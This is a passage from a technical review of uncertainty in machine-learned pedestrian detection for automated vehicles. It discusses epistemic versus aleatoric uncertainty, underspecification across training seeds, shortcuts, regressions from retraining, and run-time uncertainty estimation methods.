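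Gruber and colleagues argue that a deep network's flexibility can make model-class uncertainty negligible only if all the relevant inputs are available and free of measurement error. Many researchers assume that flexibility is enough, but even a very flexible network cannot extract a radar signal from a camera image.

They also argue that nobody can cleanly separate the parts in practice. In simple linear regression, the width of a prediction interval is proportional to the noise estimate multiplied by a square root that contains both the noise and estimation terms, so the width is not a sum of two uncertainties. The squared errors do add in the formula, but nobody can calculate the terms from real data without knowing the true average.

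### The seven factors in the other schemes

The table applies each scheme's definitions to the seven factors. Its columns follow, in order, Gansch and Adee, Kläs and Vollmer, Burton and Herd, and the statisticians.

| Factor | Kind of ignorance | Layer | Source of doubt | Statistical term | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual uncertainty | Epistemic, or ontological if nobody notices the ambiguity | None | Input space and task | None | Layers and statistics assume that the right answer is already defined |
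| Scenario coverage | Epistemic for rare situations, ontological for unlisted ones | Model fit | Data | Estimation | A gap in the test set hides the errors that a gap in training causes |
| Situation uncertainty | Aleatoric | Data quality | Input space and task | Variance of true values | Another sensor may reveal what looked random |
| Sensor properties | Aleatoric, or epistemic if nobody has studied their effect | Data quality | Data | Variance of true values | A weakness present in every test image raises the measured model fit error |
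| Labelling uncertainty | Aleatoric for slips, epistemic for an unclear rule | None | Data | Variance or bias | Wrong test labels distort the error rate itself |
| Model uncertainty | Epistemic or ontological | Model fit | Model, and assurance uncertainty | Estimation and model class | An error rate does not identify the inputs that cause errors |
| Operational domain uncertainty | Epistemic or ontological | Scope compliance | Input space and task | None | The formula assumes that training and operation follow the same statistics |

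Many factors have two entries in the first column because a factor names a place where uncertainty enters, whereas "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe its nature. A single factor can contribute both kinds, so no table can translate one list into the other row by row. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against a similar one-to-one matching in physics, where researchers are tempted to equate statistical errors with aleatoric uncertainty and systematic errors with epistemic uncertainty.

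### Is model uncertainty the same as epistemic uncertainty?

Many researchers nevertheless treat model uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty as the same thing. Arnez and colleagues do so for automated vehicles. They locate model uncertainty in the network's parameters, attribute it to training data that is too scarce or does not represent the ODD well, and expect more data to eliminate it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* also uses the two terms as synonyms.

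This equation depends on the premises that model uncertainty is a lack of knowledge rather than randomness, that the missing knowledge is about the weights, and that more data would supply it. SMIRK's pedestrian detector is a good test of these premises because its weights are fixed and anyone can read them in the published file.

The first premise holds because engineers who run the detector twice on the same image get the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. The network's decisions are not random, so any uncertainty about the next one comes from what the engineers do not know.

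The second premise fails because the engineers know every weight and still cannot say what the network will decide on images that no car has recorded yet. They also cannot test all possible images in advance. Even a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256¹⁰²⁴ possible versions, a number with 2,467 digits. Engineers lack a way to use the weights to predict reliably what the network will decide across a whole class of images, such as those showing a child at the roadside.

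The third premise conflates two uses of data. Running the existing network on more test images directly reduces the engineers' uncertainty about what that network does, even though its weights stay the same. Adding images to the training set and retraining produces a different network, which does not directly reduce their uncertainty about the old one.

The equation makes more sense before training ends, when the data leaves many settings of the weights plausible. Bayesian methods describe this with a probability distribution over the weights, but the car will run only one setting. The spread of the distribution is evidence about how well the data determines the right answer, and it would be just as large even if the engineers knew exactly what the chosen network outputs.

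Uncertainty about a network's weights is different from uncertainty about its outputs. Swapping two internal units along with all their connections changes the order of the weights but leaves every output the same. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the general point that high uncertainty about parameters need not mean that more data would change the predictions much.

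So it matters whose uncertainty is meant, and about what. Arnez and colleagues write of "the ignorance of the model", whereas Czarnecki and Salay's definition concerns people's uncertainty about what a network will do. If two engineers have the same detector and only one has read a report on its failures with long coats, that engineer is less uncertain about how it will handle the next person in a long coat. The detector still computes the same confidence score for both engineers.

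Classifications also differ in what the uncertainty is about. *JUCAL* (2026) describes epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the process that generates the data, so someone who knew the exact probability of each class for an image would have none. In driving, this is uncertainty about what is on the road. An engineer looking at a clear photograph of a pedestrian has almost no uncertainty about what it shows, but may not know whether the detector will find the person. Once the detector has processed an image of a distant smudge, the engineer knows the output but still does not know what the smudge is.

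In the broad sense used by Gansch and Adee, much of model uncertainty is epistemic, because it consists of things developers know they don't know. Machine-learning researchers usually calculate a different quantity under the name "epistemic uncertainty". Czarnecki and Salay may have encouraged confusion between the two by proposing Bayesian deep learning as a run-time measure of model uncertainty. Such a measure does not track what engineers know, but it can be a useful warning sign, since they often know least about a network where its training data was thin.

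### A disputed distinction

Researchers also disagree about whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are well defined in the first place. The most widely used formula starts from entropy, written H, which is higher the more evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For a prediction y that depends on uncertain weights θ, the formula is

H[p(y)] = E[H[p(y|θ)]] + I(y;θ).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the predictions made with each plausible set of weights, and counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much those predictions differ and counts as epistemic uncertainty.

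Suppose two networks are equally plausible. If both give a probability of 0.5 that a pedestrian is present, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 1 and the other gives 0, the average probability and the total uncertainty are still the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the second case, where the data has ruled out everything except two extremes, to show how far definitions of epistemic uncertainty diverge. Researchers who define it as disagreement between models find the maximum there, while those who define it by how many models remain plausible find almost none. For a third group, the answer depends on how much training data lies near the input. Researchers also disagree about the bias of a model class that is too simple. Some count it as aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, and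 others count it as epistemic because a better model class can.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the situation is described. A coin toss is random for most purposes, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this example that the distinction is unambiguous only within a single model of analysis.

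Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that two common ideas about epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. One is that more training data removes it, and the other is that it equals the mutual information. The proof uses a world with two regions. All training data comes from the first, where labels are fair coin flips. In the second, a hidden switch determines every label. A label in the second region has one bit of uncertainty, and the mutual information counts all of it as epistemic because anyone who knew the switch's setting would know the label. More training data cannot remove this uncertainty because data from the first region never reveals the setting, although a single observation from the second region would.

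Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that requires data from elsewhere. A fleet that records only by day faces a similar problem, since more daytime images show little about how pedestrians look at night. Collecting more of the same data can still reduce the second part if it includes a few examples from elsewhere, but they do not help much at first. If one image in a million is such an example, Young's bound implies that after half a million images at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains on average.

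One could object that "reducible" only meant that some data could, in principle, reduce the uncertainty. Young answers that common practice relies on the stricter meaning, for example when researchers validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows.

The two uncertainties are also hard to separate when measured. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Estimates meant to capture randomness were about as good at detecting unfamiliar inputs as those meant to capture ignorance. These results do not prove that the concepts are the same, since poor estimates of two different things can also be correlated.

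Keeping the distinction has some practical support. Gruber and colleagues cite work on active learning, in which developers choose which unlabelled examples to have labelled next. In that work, choosing examples with high estimated epistemic uncertainty improved models more than choosing at random or by total entropy. A rough measure can help with that choice even if nobody agrees on exactly what it measures. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) also keeps the distinction, while acknowledging doubts about whether the two parts separate cleanly in large models.

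Bickford Smith and colleagues instead define uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects from the best available action, given current beliefs. Suppose the loss is 1 for braking unnecessarily and 1,000 for failing to brake for a pedestrian. If someone believes there is a 10% chance of a pedestrian ahead, braking has an expected loss of 0.9 and driving on has one of 100, so the uncertainty is 0.9. If the task were instead to predict whether a pedestrian is present, with squared error as the loss, the same belief would give an uncertainty of 0.09. This definition makes clear whose beliefs and which decision the uncertainty depends on, but it requires a loss function, and people may not agree on how large a loss to assign to a collision.

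The dispute was still open in late 2026. *Position* (2026), a November paper unrelated to the one by Kirchhof and colleagues, notes that researchers keep redefining the terms implicitly and inconsistently. Czarnecki and Salay's definition of model uncertainty avoids much of this trouble because it concerns what a network has learned and what it will decide, and can be used without first classifying the uncertainty. However, the definition does not come with a formula.

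### Does the problem come from AI or from the open world?

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), by Nolte, Salem and colleagues at TU Braunschweig and several German companies, raises a different objection. The paper accepts that engineers cannot predict what an automated vehicle will do, but questions whether trained networks are mainly responsible. It argues that researchers and standards separate "AI-related" safety problems too sharply from others.

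Their argument starts from the open context, meaning that developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will encounter on public roads, however they build the software. A team that writes every rule by hand also has to decide which objects and situations to plan for, and will miss some. Nolte and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the need to define the input space sets AI apart. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the established process of checking a system against its requirements step by step. Nolte and colleagues answer that the open context also breaks this process.

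Nolte and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The car is going too fast to stop in time because its specification did not cover hidden areas that might contain people. Hand-written software would fail in the same way. The remedy becomes specific to AI only if the developers choose a trained network, in which case they might require the training data to contain labelled hidden areas. Nolte and colleagues want engineers to analyse the required behaviour first, without assuming any particular technology, and then consider AI-specific risks.

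They grant that several risks are specific to AI. A network has so many interacting parameters that engineers cannot follow how it works or explain an output. Small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output. Other concerns specific to trained systems are the labels, class balance and coverage of a data set, and how a network's test scores relate to the safety of the whole vehicle.

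The first two of these concessions come very close to model uncertainty. Engineers cannot be sure what a black-box network has learned, or what a network sensitive to small changes will decide. A defender of the seven factors can therefore accept most of the objection. The list already separates model uncertainty from situation uncertainty and sensor properties, both of which would exist without a network. In the case of the parked cars, missing a person whom no sensor could detect would not count as a fault of the network.

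The objection does expose a gap in the list. Czarnecki and Salay present all seven factors as sources of uncertainty when developers use machine learning, but do not say which would remain without it. Engineers can find out by imagining hand-written software in place of the network. A vague definition of "pedestrian", a hidden child and a weak camera would still create uncertainty, but training labels would no longer matter.

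The answer is less clear-cut for model uncertainty, because large hand-written programs can also behave in ways their programmers did not expect. The rule that discarded the tracking history in the Tempe crash was part of the system's design, but investigators could describe it in a sentence and Uber could change it. When a trained detector misses an adult in clear daylight, engineers can follow every multiplication from the image to the output without finding a comparable rule to correct. This is a difference of degree, but it affects how much engineers can learn from a failure and how confidently they can predict the next one.

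The open world and the trained network also make each other's effects worse. If a factory camera could produce only a thousand different images, engineers could run the network on all of them and record every decision it could make, even if they did not know what rule it had learned. On public roads they cannot test every possible image, so they have to generalise from the ones they have tested, and they have little basis for doing so when they cannot read the network's rule.

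## Why training does not settle what a network will decide

Training does not always produce the same rule, so engineers who cannot read a network's rule cannot rely on its training to predict its decisions. Very many settings of the weights achieve low error on the training images, and chance helps determine which one a car will run. The differences between these settings may appear only on images unlike those in the training and test sets.

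### A detector with two weights

A detector with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. Its first input, x₁, is 1 if an object has an upright shape and 0 otherwise. Its second, x₂, is 1 if the object is on a pavement and 0 otherwise. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the detector reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. In the training data, the two inputs always have the same value. Every pedestrian is upright and on a pavement, so its inputs are (1,1) and its target score is 1. Every other object has inputs (0,0) and a target score of 0.

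The score for (0,0) is 0 whatever the weights are, so those examples have no effect on training. For (1,1) the squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Its slope with respect to either weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. The steps bring the sum w₁ + w₂ to 1 but leave the difference w₁ − w₂ at its random starting value.

One training run starts with weights (0.3, −0.1) and another with (−0.1, 0.3). Both pairs sum to 0.2, so training raises every weight by 0.4. The first run produces detector A, with weights (0.7, 0.3), and the second produces detector B, with weights (0.3, 0.7). Both score 1 for every pedestrian in the data and 0 for everything else, and both would pass any test of the same kind perfectly. When an upright person steps into the road, giving the input (1, 0), detector A scores 0.7 and reports a pedestrian, while detector B scores 0.3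 and does not. When the input is (0, 1), from a flat cardboard box on the pavement, detector B raises a false alarm and detector A does not.

No number of extra images of people on pavements would determine the weights, but a single labelled image of a person in the road would, because only the weights (1, 0) fit both that image and the old ones. The developers could also remove the randomness by starting every run at (0, 0). Both weights would then end at 0.5, so every run would produce the same detector. That detector would miss the person in the road, because the person would score exactly 0.5, which is not above the cut-off.

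Underspecification is the condition in which training and ordinary testing leave open which of many equally accurate networks results. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports it in fields from medical imaging to language processing. One of the paper's simplest cases is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, so many pairs of values fit those counts equally well. The forecasts of the peak from these pairs can differ by orders of magnitude.

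### Fifty networks with the same accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in real image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed between copies. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. They then tested all the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on the same photographs with severe artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

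| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Only the random seed differed in the training of the ResNet-50 copies, and they performed almost the same on ordinary photographs. On pixelated photographs, the spread in their performance was more than twenty times as large. Changing the brightness barely widened the spread, so the effect depends on how the images are changed.

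Averages also don't show how often the copies disagreed. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet photographs. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%.

Very little randomness is enough to make trained networks disagree. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) describes an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in the starting weights led to as much disagreement as changing the seed. Jordan repeated the experiment and got the same result, but found that the result depends on how long training lasts.

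### Larger models and driving data

Newer and larger models show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapts a speech-recognition model six times, each with a different seed. The word error rates differ by at most 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. For a model with a decoder four times as large, adapted with only three seeds, the ranges are 0.06 and 2.66 points. Three results usually lie closer together than six, so the smaller second range does not prove that a larger decoder reduces the variation.

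Detectors also vary from one random seed to another. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts vision-language models to new detection tasks from a few examples, and the standard deviation across three seeds averages 28% of the mean precision. A few examples constrain a model only loosely, so a road detector trained on a large data set would probably vary less.

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) examines person detection with YOLOv3, an earlier relative of SMIRK's network. Randomly switching off some of the network's internal units produces variants of nearly equal accuracy, but their boxes around people conflict in 30% to 50% of the images. The variants all come from one trained network because retraining would have taken too long, so the rate of disagreement between separately trained networks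 may differ.

The largest differences in driving come from older simulator studies of networks that learn to drive by imitating recorded drivers. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that the success rate of one such model, trained twelve times, can vary by up to 42% in dense traffic. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet cuts this variation from 23% to 4% on empty roads, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020), the best seed of the same model succeeds twice as often as the worst. In these tests, each decision changes what the car encounters next, so a small difference between two networks can grow over a drive.

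*CLOVER* (2026) reports a much more reassuring result. It trains a driving planner with three seeds, and the resulting planners score 94.488, 94.502 and 94.492 on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark. This is good evidence that the average score on that benchmark is stable, but it does not show whether the three planners make the same choice in each scene or how much their choices would differ on unfamiliar roads.

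Many driving results rest on a single training run. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) reports benchmark figures from one trained model and notes that the full evaluation is expensive. *MOVER* (2026) uses three seeds for its simulator tests but one for its tests on recorded drives, and it warns against interpreting differences of a few millimetres between separately trained models. For medical imaging, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) calculated in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* that if accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, one model has to beat another by more than three points before anyone can be confident that it is better. The one-point figure is based on small data sets, so the three-point margin may be too strict for large driving benchmarks.

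### Shortcuts

Detector B relied mainly on the pavement, which is a shortcut, meaning a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots.

Sometimes the shortcut carries information that the rest of the image lacks. A doctor may have drawn the ink mark after an examination whose findings the photograph does not show, so the most accurate network for such photographs has to use the mark, and every seed leads to the same flaw. In other cases the image contains everything the network needs, and the shortcut works equally well on the training data, like the pavement in the worked example. Different seeds can then lead to different features. D'Amour and colleagues argue that this is often the case in perception. Developers can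 expose this second kind of flaw by training several networks and looking for disagreement, but the comparison would miss the reliance on ink marks because all the networks would agree.

Shortcuts are easy to find in driving. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes planners that get competitive scores using only the car's own state of motion and its navigation instructions, with no information about the road ahead. A good score on the same test therefore cannot show that another planner interprets its camera images properly. According to the paper, newer planners built on vision-language models score better in simulated driving, but the reason is unclear because standard driving scores cannot distinguish causal reasoning from shortcuts in the language.

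A detector may learn to rely on the background as well as the object. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) notes that background takes up more pixels than any object class in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from German cities, and that detectors tend to mix an object's features with those of its surroundings.

*ContextShift* (2026) tests this dependence by taking objects from a standard set of photographs and placing them against other backgrounds. It grades each pairing by how much more often the object and the background occur together than chance would predict. The detectors missed objects mostly because they proposed fewer candidate boxes, rather than because they gave the right box a low score. Lowering the threshold would catch pedestrians with low scores, but not those for whom the network proposed no box. Changing the surroundings of objects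 during training improved the detectors, much as the one image of a person in the road corrects the two-weight detector.

### Small changes to the input

A network can also fail on an image almost identical to one it handles correctly. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) call this a lack of robustness. They distinguish it from a lack of generalisation, which is poor performance on data unlike the training data. They trace such limitations either to "nurture", such as biased data or poor labels, or to "nature", the structure of the network. Better data and training can often correct the effects of nurture, but sensitivity to small changes may come partly from the network's structure.

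Simple arithmetic shows how structure alone can cause this. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and a score is the sum of all the pixels, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds only 0.0001 per pixel, but 1 in total. A person would hardly notice the change, yet it is enough to turn a clear "no" into a clear "yes". If each pixel instead changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.01. A detector can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail on a particular pattern that changes each pixel no more than the noise did.

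Which input changes harm a network depends partly on chance in training. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically, comparing versions that had different random weights but the same error on ordinary inputs. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one version, roughly tripled that version's error and barely affected the others. A list of changes that are dangerous for one network may therefore be of little use for its successor.

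Some methods can prove that no change up to a given size will alter a network's output for a particular image. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the share of images with such a proof varies greatly between networks trained with different random seeds. Choosing the seed with the most proofs does not reliably help, because a seed that does well on one test set may not do well on another. The correlation between test sets is at least 96.6% for networks that read handwritten digits, but weak for networks that classify images of frost on Mars.

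Pavlitska and colleagues cite attacks in which a specially designed patch fooled a vehicle's perception system. These attacks prove that physical changes can cause perception errors. They are weak evidence of how often dirt, wear or rain does so, because accidental changes are unlikely to match a network's weights as closely as a designed patch does.

### Errors that retraining introduces

To correct a weakness with more data or a different type of model, developers have to train again. The new network may handle the cases that prompted the change but fail on others that the old one handled. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such a new error a negative flip. They compared two copies of the network ResNet-152 that differed only in their starting weights. Both had an accuracy of 78.3% on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences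 divide evenly, replacing one copy with the other would correct errors on 5.2% of the images and introduce errors on as many. Even when ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, a much less accurate network, about 3% of the images went from right to wrong.

Developers can reduce this effect. Yan and colleagues added a penalty to the loss function for departing from the old network's outputs, with extra weight on images the old network had classified correctly. For one type of network, negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, while the overall error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%.

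More training data does not prevent new errors either. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a 2020 collection of technical notes, describes a network used for a task unrelated to driving. After engineers retrained it on twice as much data, it misclassified 784 test items that it had previously classified correctly.

A team from Fujitsu and Japan's National Institute of Informatics tried to repair a trained network by adjusting a small number of its weights instead of fully retraining it (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025, *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*). The network sorts images of cars into seven classes, and the team tried 66 combinations of settings. When they allowed no correct answer in the training or test data to become wrong, they could repair only one failure or none. Failures on partly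 hidden cars were harder to repair without causing new errors than failures on front or back views, perhaps because a car can be partly hidden in so many different ways. The network was for security uses, but partly hidden road users are just as much a concern for a driving system.

In some vehicle designs, replacing the perception network with one that is just as good can make the car drive worse. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car whose driving policy, the part that chooses the car's actions, takes the perception network's internal features as direct input. They replaced the perception network with one that differed only in its random starting weights and left the policy unchanged. When the car had to turn right at a junction without traffic lights and merge into dense traffic, its driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91, and it completed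 only 54% of its route on average.

The new network was almost as accurate as the old one, but it arranged its features differently, so the policy received numbers it had not been trained to use. A linear conversion between the two sets of features brought the score back to 96.00. A planner that receives a list of objects and positions would not have this particular problem, because the list has the same format whichever network produces it. A collapse this large would also be obvious in testing, whereas developers could easily overlook a few negative flips among millions of images.

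Updates have also caused failures on public roads, such as those that led to Waymo's 2025 recall over school buses, although the recall form does not establish that a retrained network was responsible.

It would help to know in advance which decisions an update will change. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) treats every nearly equally accurate model as a possible successor and uses the disagreements among them to estimate how many predictions will flip. A version of this idea that needs less computation works well on chemistry data. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), training one extra model on resampled data and noting where it disagrees with the original predicts the flips better than the original model's entropy does, on all eight data sets. Success may depend on the field. For language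 models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds no signal that works in every case.

### Does familiar accuracy predict unfamiliar accuracy?

A network that is more accurate on familiar data is usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too, so a developer could object that these failures matter less as networks improve. D'Amour and colleagues cite three studies in which larger models trained on more data improved on many kinds of shifted image, closely in line with their improvement on ordinary ones. Their own results fit this pattern, since BiT is more accurate than ResNet-50 on every kind of test image in the table above. Accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a sensible guide for a team choosing between an old network and a much better one.

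The correlation concerns which network does better and does not guarantee that either does well. *BDD100K* (2018) compares networks that divide street images into road, vehicles, signs and so on. Networks trained on Cityscapes do much worse on images mainly from the United States, and vice versa. In one example, the network trained on Cityscapes, a mainly German dataset, fails to recognise an American traffic sign.

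The correlation also weakens or disappears among networks that are about equally accurate. Across the 50 copies of ResNet-50, accuracy on ordinary photographs had no statistically clear relationship with accuracy on damaged ones. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50, a value compatible with zero, and 0.47 for BiT.

Jordan found a likely reason in an experiment with 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy on the test set. But the quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test images were on average only 0.02% better than the others on the other half, so almost all of the difference came from luck with particular images. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only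 0.033 percentage points. Real differences in accuracy were therefore so small that they could hardly be used to predict anything else.

For a task with two classes, Jordan also derived that, under certain conditions, the variance this luck causes in the measured error rate between seeds is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. With an error rate of 4% and 5,000 test images, the variance is 0.04/10,000, and the standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points. Choosing the best of several seeds by such small differences would achieve almost nothing.

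Real differences in accuracy between seeds do appear once the data shifts. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated that the true standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. With that much variation, 50 training runs would typically include two networks whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. Jordan could not explain why the variation grows with the shift.

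Networks of different types can also perform equally well on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares two networks that outline features such as polyps in medical images, one trained from scratch and the other adapted from a large general-purpose model. When both are trained on a quarter of the polyp images, the adapted model scores 0.050 higher on familiar data and 0.135 higher on unfamiliar data. When both are trained on all the polyp images, they are level on familiar data, but the adapted model still does better on unfamiliar data, an advantage that a developer testing only on familiar data would miss.

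Even a perfect correlation would only predict averages, and a car has to decide about one scene at a time. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks classified one particular test picture correctly. Someone who knew the training procedure could predict the next network's overall accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point, but could do little better than guess whether it would get that picture right. Knowing its other mistakes would not help much, because Jordan found that errors on different pictures were almost independent. Developers can use disagreement between several networks to estimate uncertainty about such a picture, but each network still gives its own fixed answer.

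Two detectors that each miss an average of one pedestrian in a thousand can also pose very different risks. One might miss people at random, so it would almost certainly detect any given person in a wheelchair. The other might miss everyone in a wheelchair, if they make up one in a thousand of the pedestrians in the test set.

### What inspection can reveal

In the two-weight example, an engineer who reads the weights (0.3, 0.7) can see that the detector relies more on the pavement than on the upright shape, and can predict its failure before anyone steps into the road. SMIRK's network has 7.5 million weights, none with a label such as "pavement", so engineers need indirect methods.

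Li and colleagues compared the internal features of two separately trained perception networks by giving them the same inputs. The features became more alike in the deeper layers, closer to the output. They also connected one network to the other's decoder, the part that turns features into a map of the surroundings. The overlap between the resulting map and the correct one averaged 0.203, compared with 0.586 when the network used its own decoder. When the features first went through a linear conversion, the overlap rose to 0.567. Both networks had therefore extracted much the same information about the scene but arranged it differently.

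This is encouraging because it suggests that chance in training affects how features are arranged more than what they represent. But a network can contain information without using it for a decision. Detectors A and B receive the same two features, so an engineer could recover "upright shape" from the inputs of either one, but only detector A gives that feature enough weight to detect the person in the road. Li and colleagues also caution that similar features do not make two networks equivalent.

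Other methods estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output, which can reveal differences between equally accurate networks. For a pedestrian on the pavement, both two-weight detectors score 1, but the upright shape contributes 0.7 of that score in detector A and 0.3 in detector B. With reliable estimates, an engineer could spot the shortcut using only familiar images.

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured how much such contributions differ between similarly good models of driving scenes. The models predicted a car's action, such as going straight or steering left, from the distances, positions and movements of the objects around it. The team trained 100 models based on decision trees. From 116 neural networks, they kept the 32 whose performance was within 5% of the best. For each scene, they ranked the features by their estimated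 contribution and scored how well the rankings matched, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The average score was 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the neural networks. For correct predictions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.14. Agreement was higher on which few features mattered most.

Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether the models had found different valid reasons or whether some relied on accidental patterns, because their data set had too few labels. A scene may contain two good reasons to stop, such as a person on a crossing and a ball rolling into the street. The models also worked from ready-made descriptions, so the numbers may differ for networks that process camera images. If the disagreement is real, an explanation applies only to the network it came from.

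## What run-time uncertainty estimates measure

An uncertainty estimate is a number meant to show how far to trust a particular output. A detector's ordinary confidence score can serve this purpose, but it is often too high, especially on inputs unlike the training data, so researchers have developed other estimates. Equally accurate networks often give different outputs for an unfamiliar scene, so some estimates compare several networks, or several versions of one network, while the car drives. Others need only a single pass through a single network.

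### Comparing several networks

Ideally, a prediction would take account of every setting of the weights that the training data leaves plausible. The Bayesian formula for this is

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw.

Here x is the image, D is the training data, p(y|x, w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the answer y, and p(w|D) is how plausible those weights are given the data. The integral averages p(y|x, w) over all possible weights, counting more plausible weights more heavily.

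The two-weight detector shows why this helps. Every pair of weights that fits its training data gives a person on a pavement the same score, but the score for a person in the road varies from pair to pair, which shows that the training data doesn't determine it.

Nobody can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights, so researchers approximate it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reviews the main methods. Variational inference describes each weight by a simple distribution, usually a bell curve. Training then finds a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of adjustable values. In operation, the software draws several sets of weights, runs the network once with each set, and averages the outputs. Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling comes closer to the true distribution but requires far more computation.

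Monte Carlo dropout takes much less computation to train. Many developers already use dropout during training, randomly switching off some of the network's units so that the units depend less on one another. If they leave it on in operation and run the network several times on the same input, each pass uses a different set of units and can give a different output. The average serves as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty estimate. The passes all use parts of the same trained network, so they tend to share its mistakes. The spread also depends on the fraction of units switched off, which the developers choose.

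To build a deep ensemble, developers train several networks separately, usually about five, with different random seeds. The car runs all of them on each image. Detectors A and B from the two-weight example form a small ensemble, and their outputs differ for the person in the road.

Gillis and Trappenberg report that deep ensembles have generally done better than dropout and variational inference, particularly under distribution shift. The usual explanation is that training with different seeds produces very different weights, whereas the other two methods explore only weights close to a single setting. Methods that approximate an ensemble with fewer computing resources can lose this advantage. For example, the members of a BatchEnsemble share most of their weights and produce nearly identical outputs.

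### Estimates from a single pass

An evidential network outputs amounts of evidence instead of just a probability. *Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to YOLOv8, a later relative of SMIRK's network. For each class, the modified network computes evidence e that the object belongs to the class and evidence ê that it does not. The probability is (e + 1)/(e + ê + 2), and the uncertainty is 2/(e + ê + 2).

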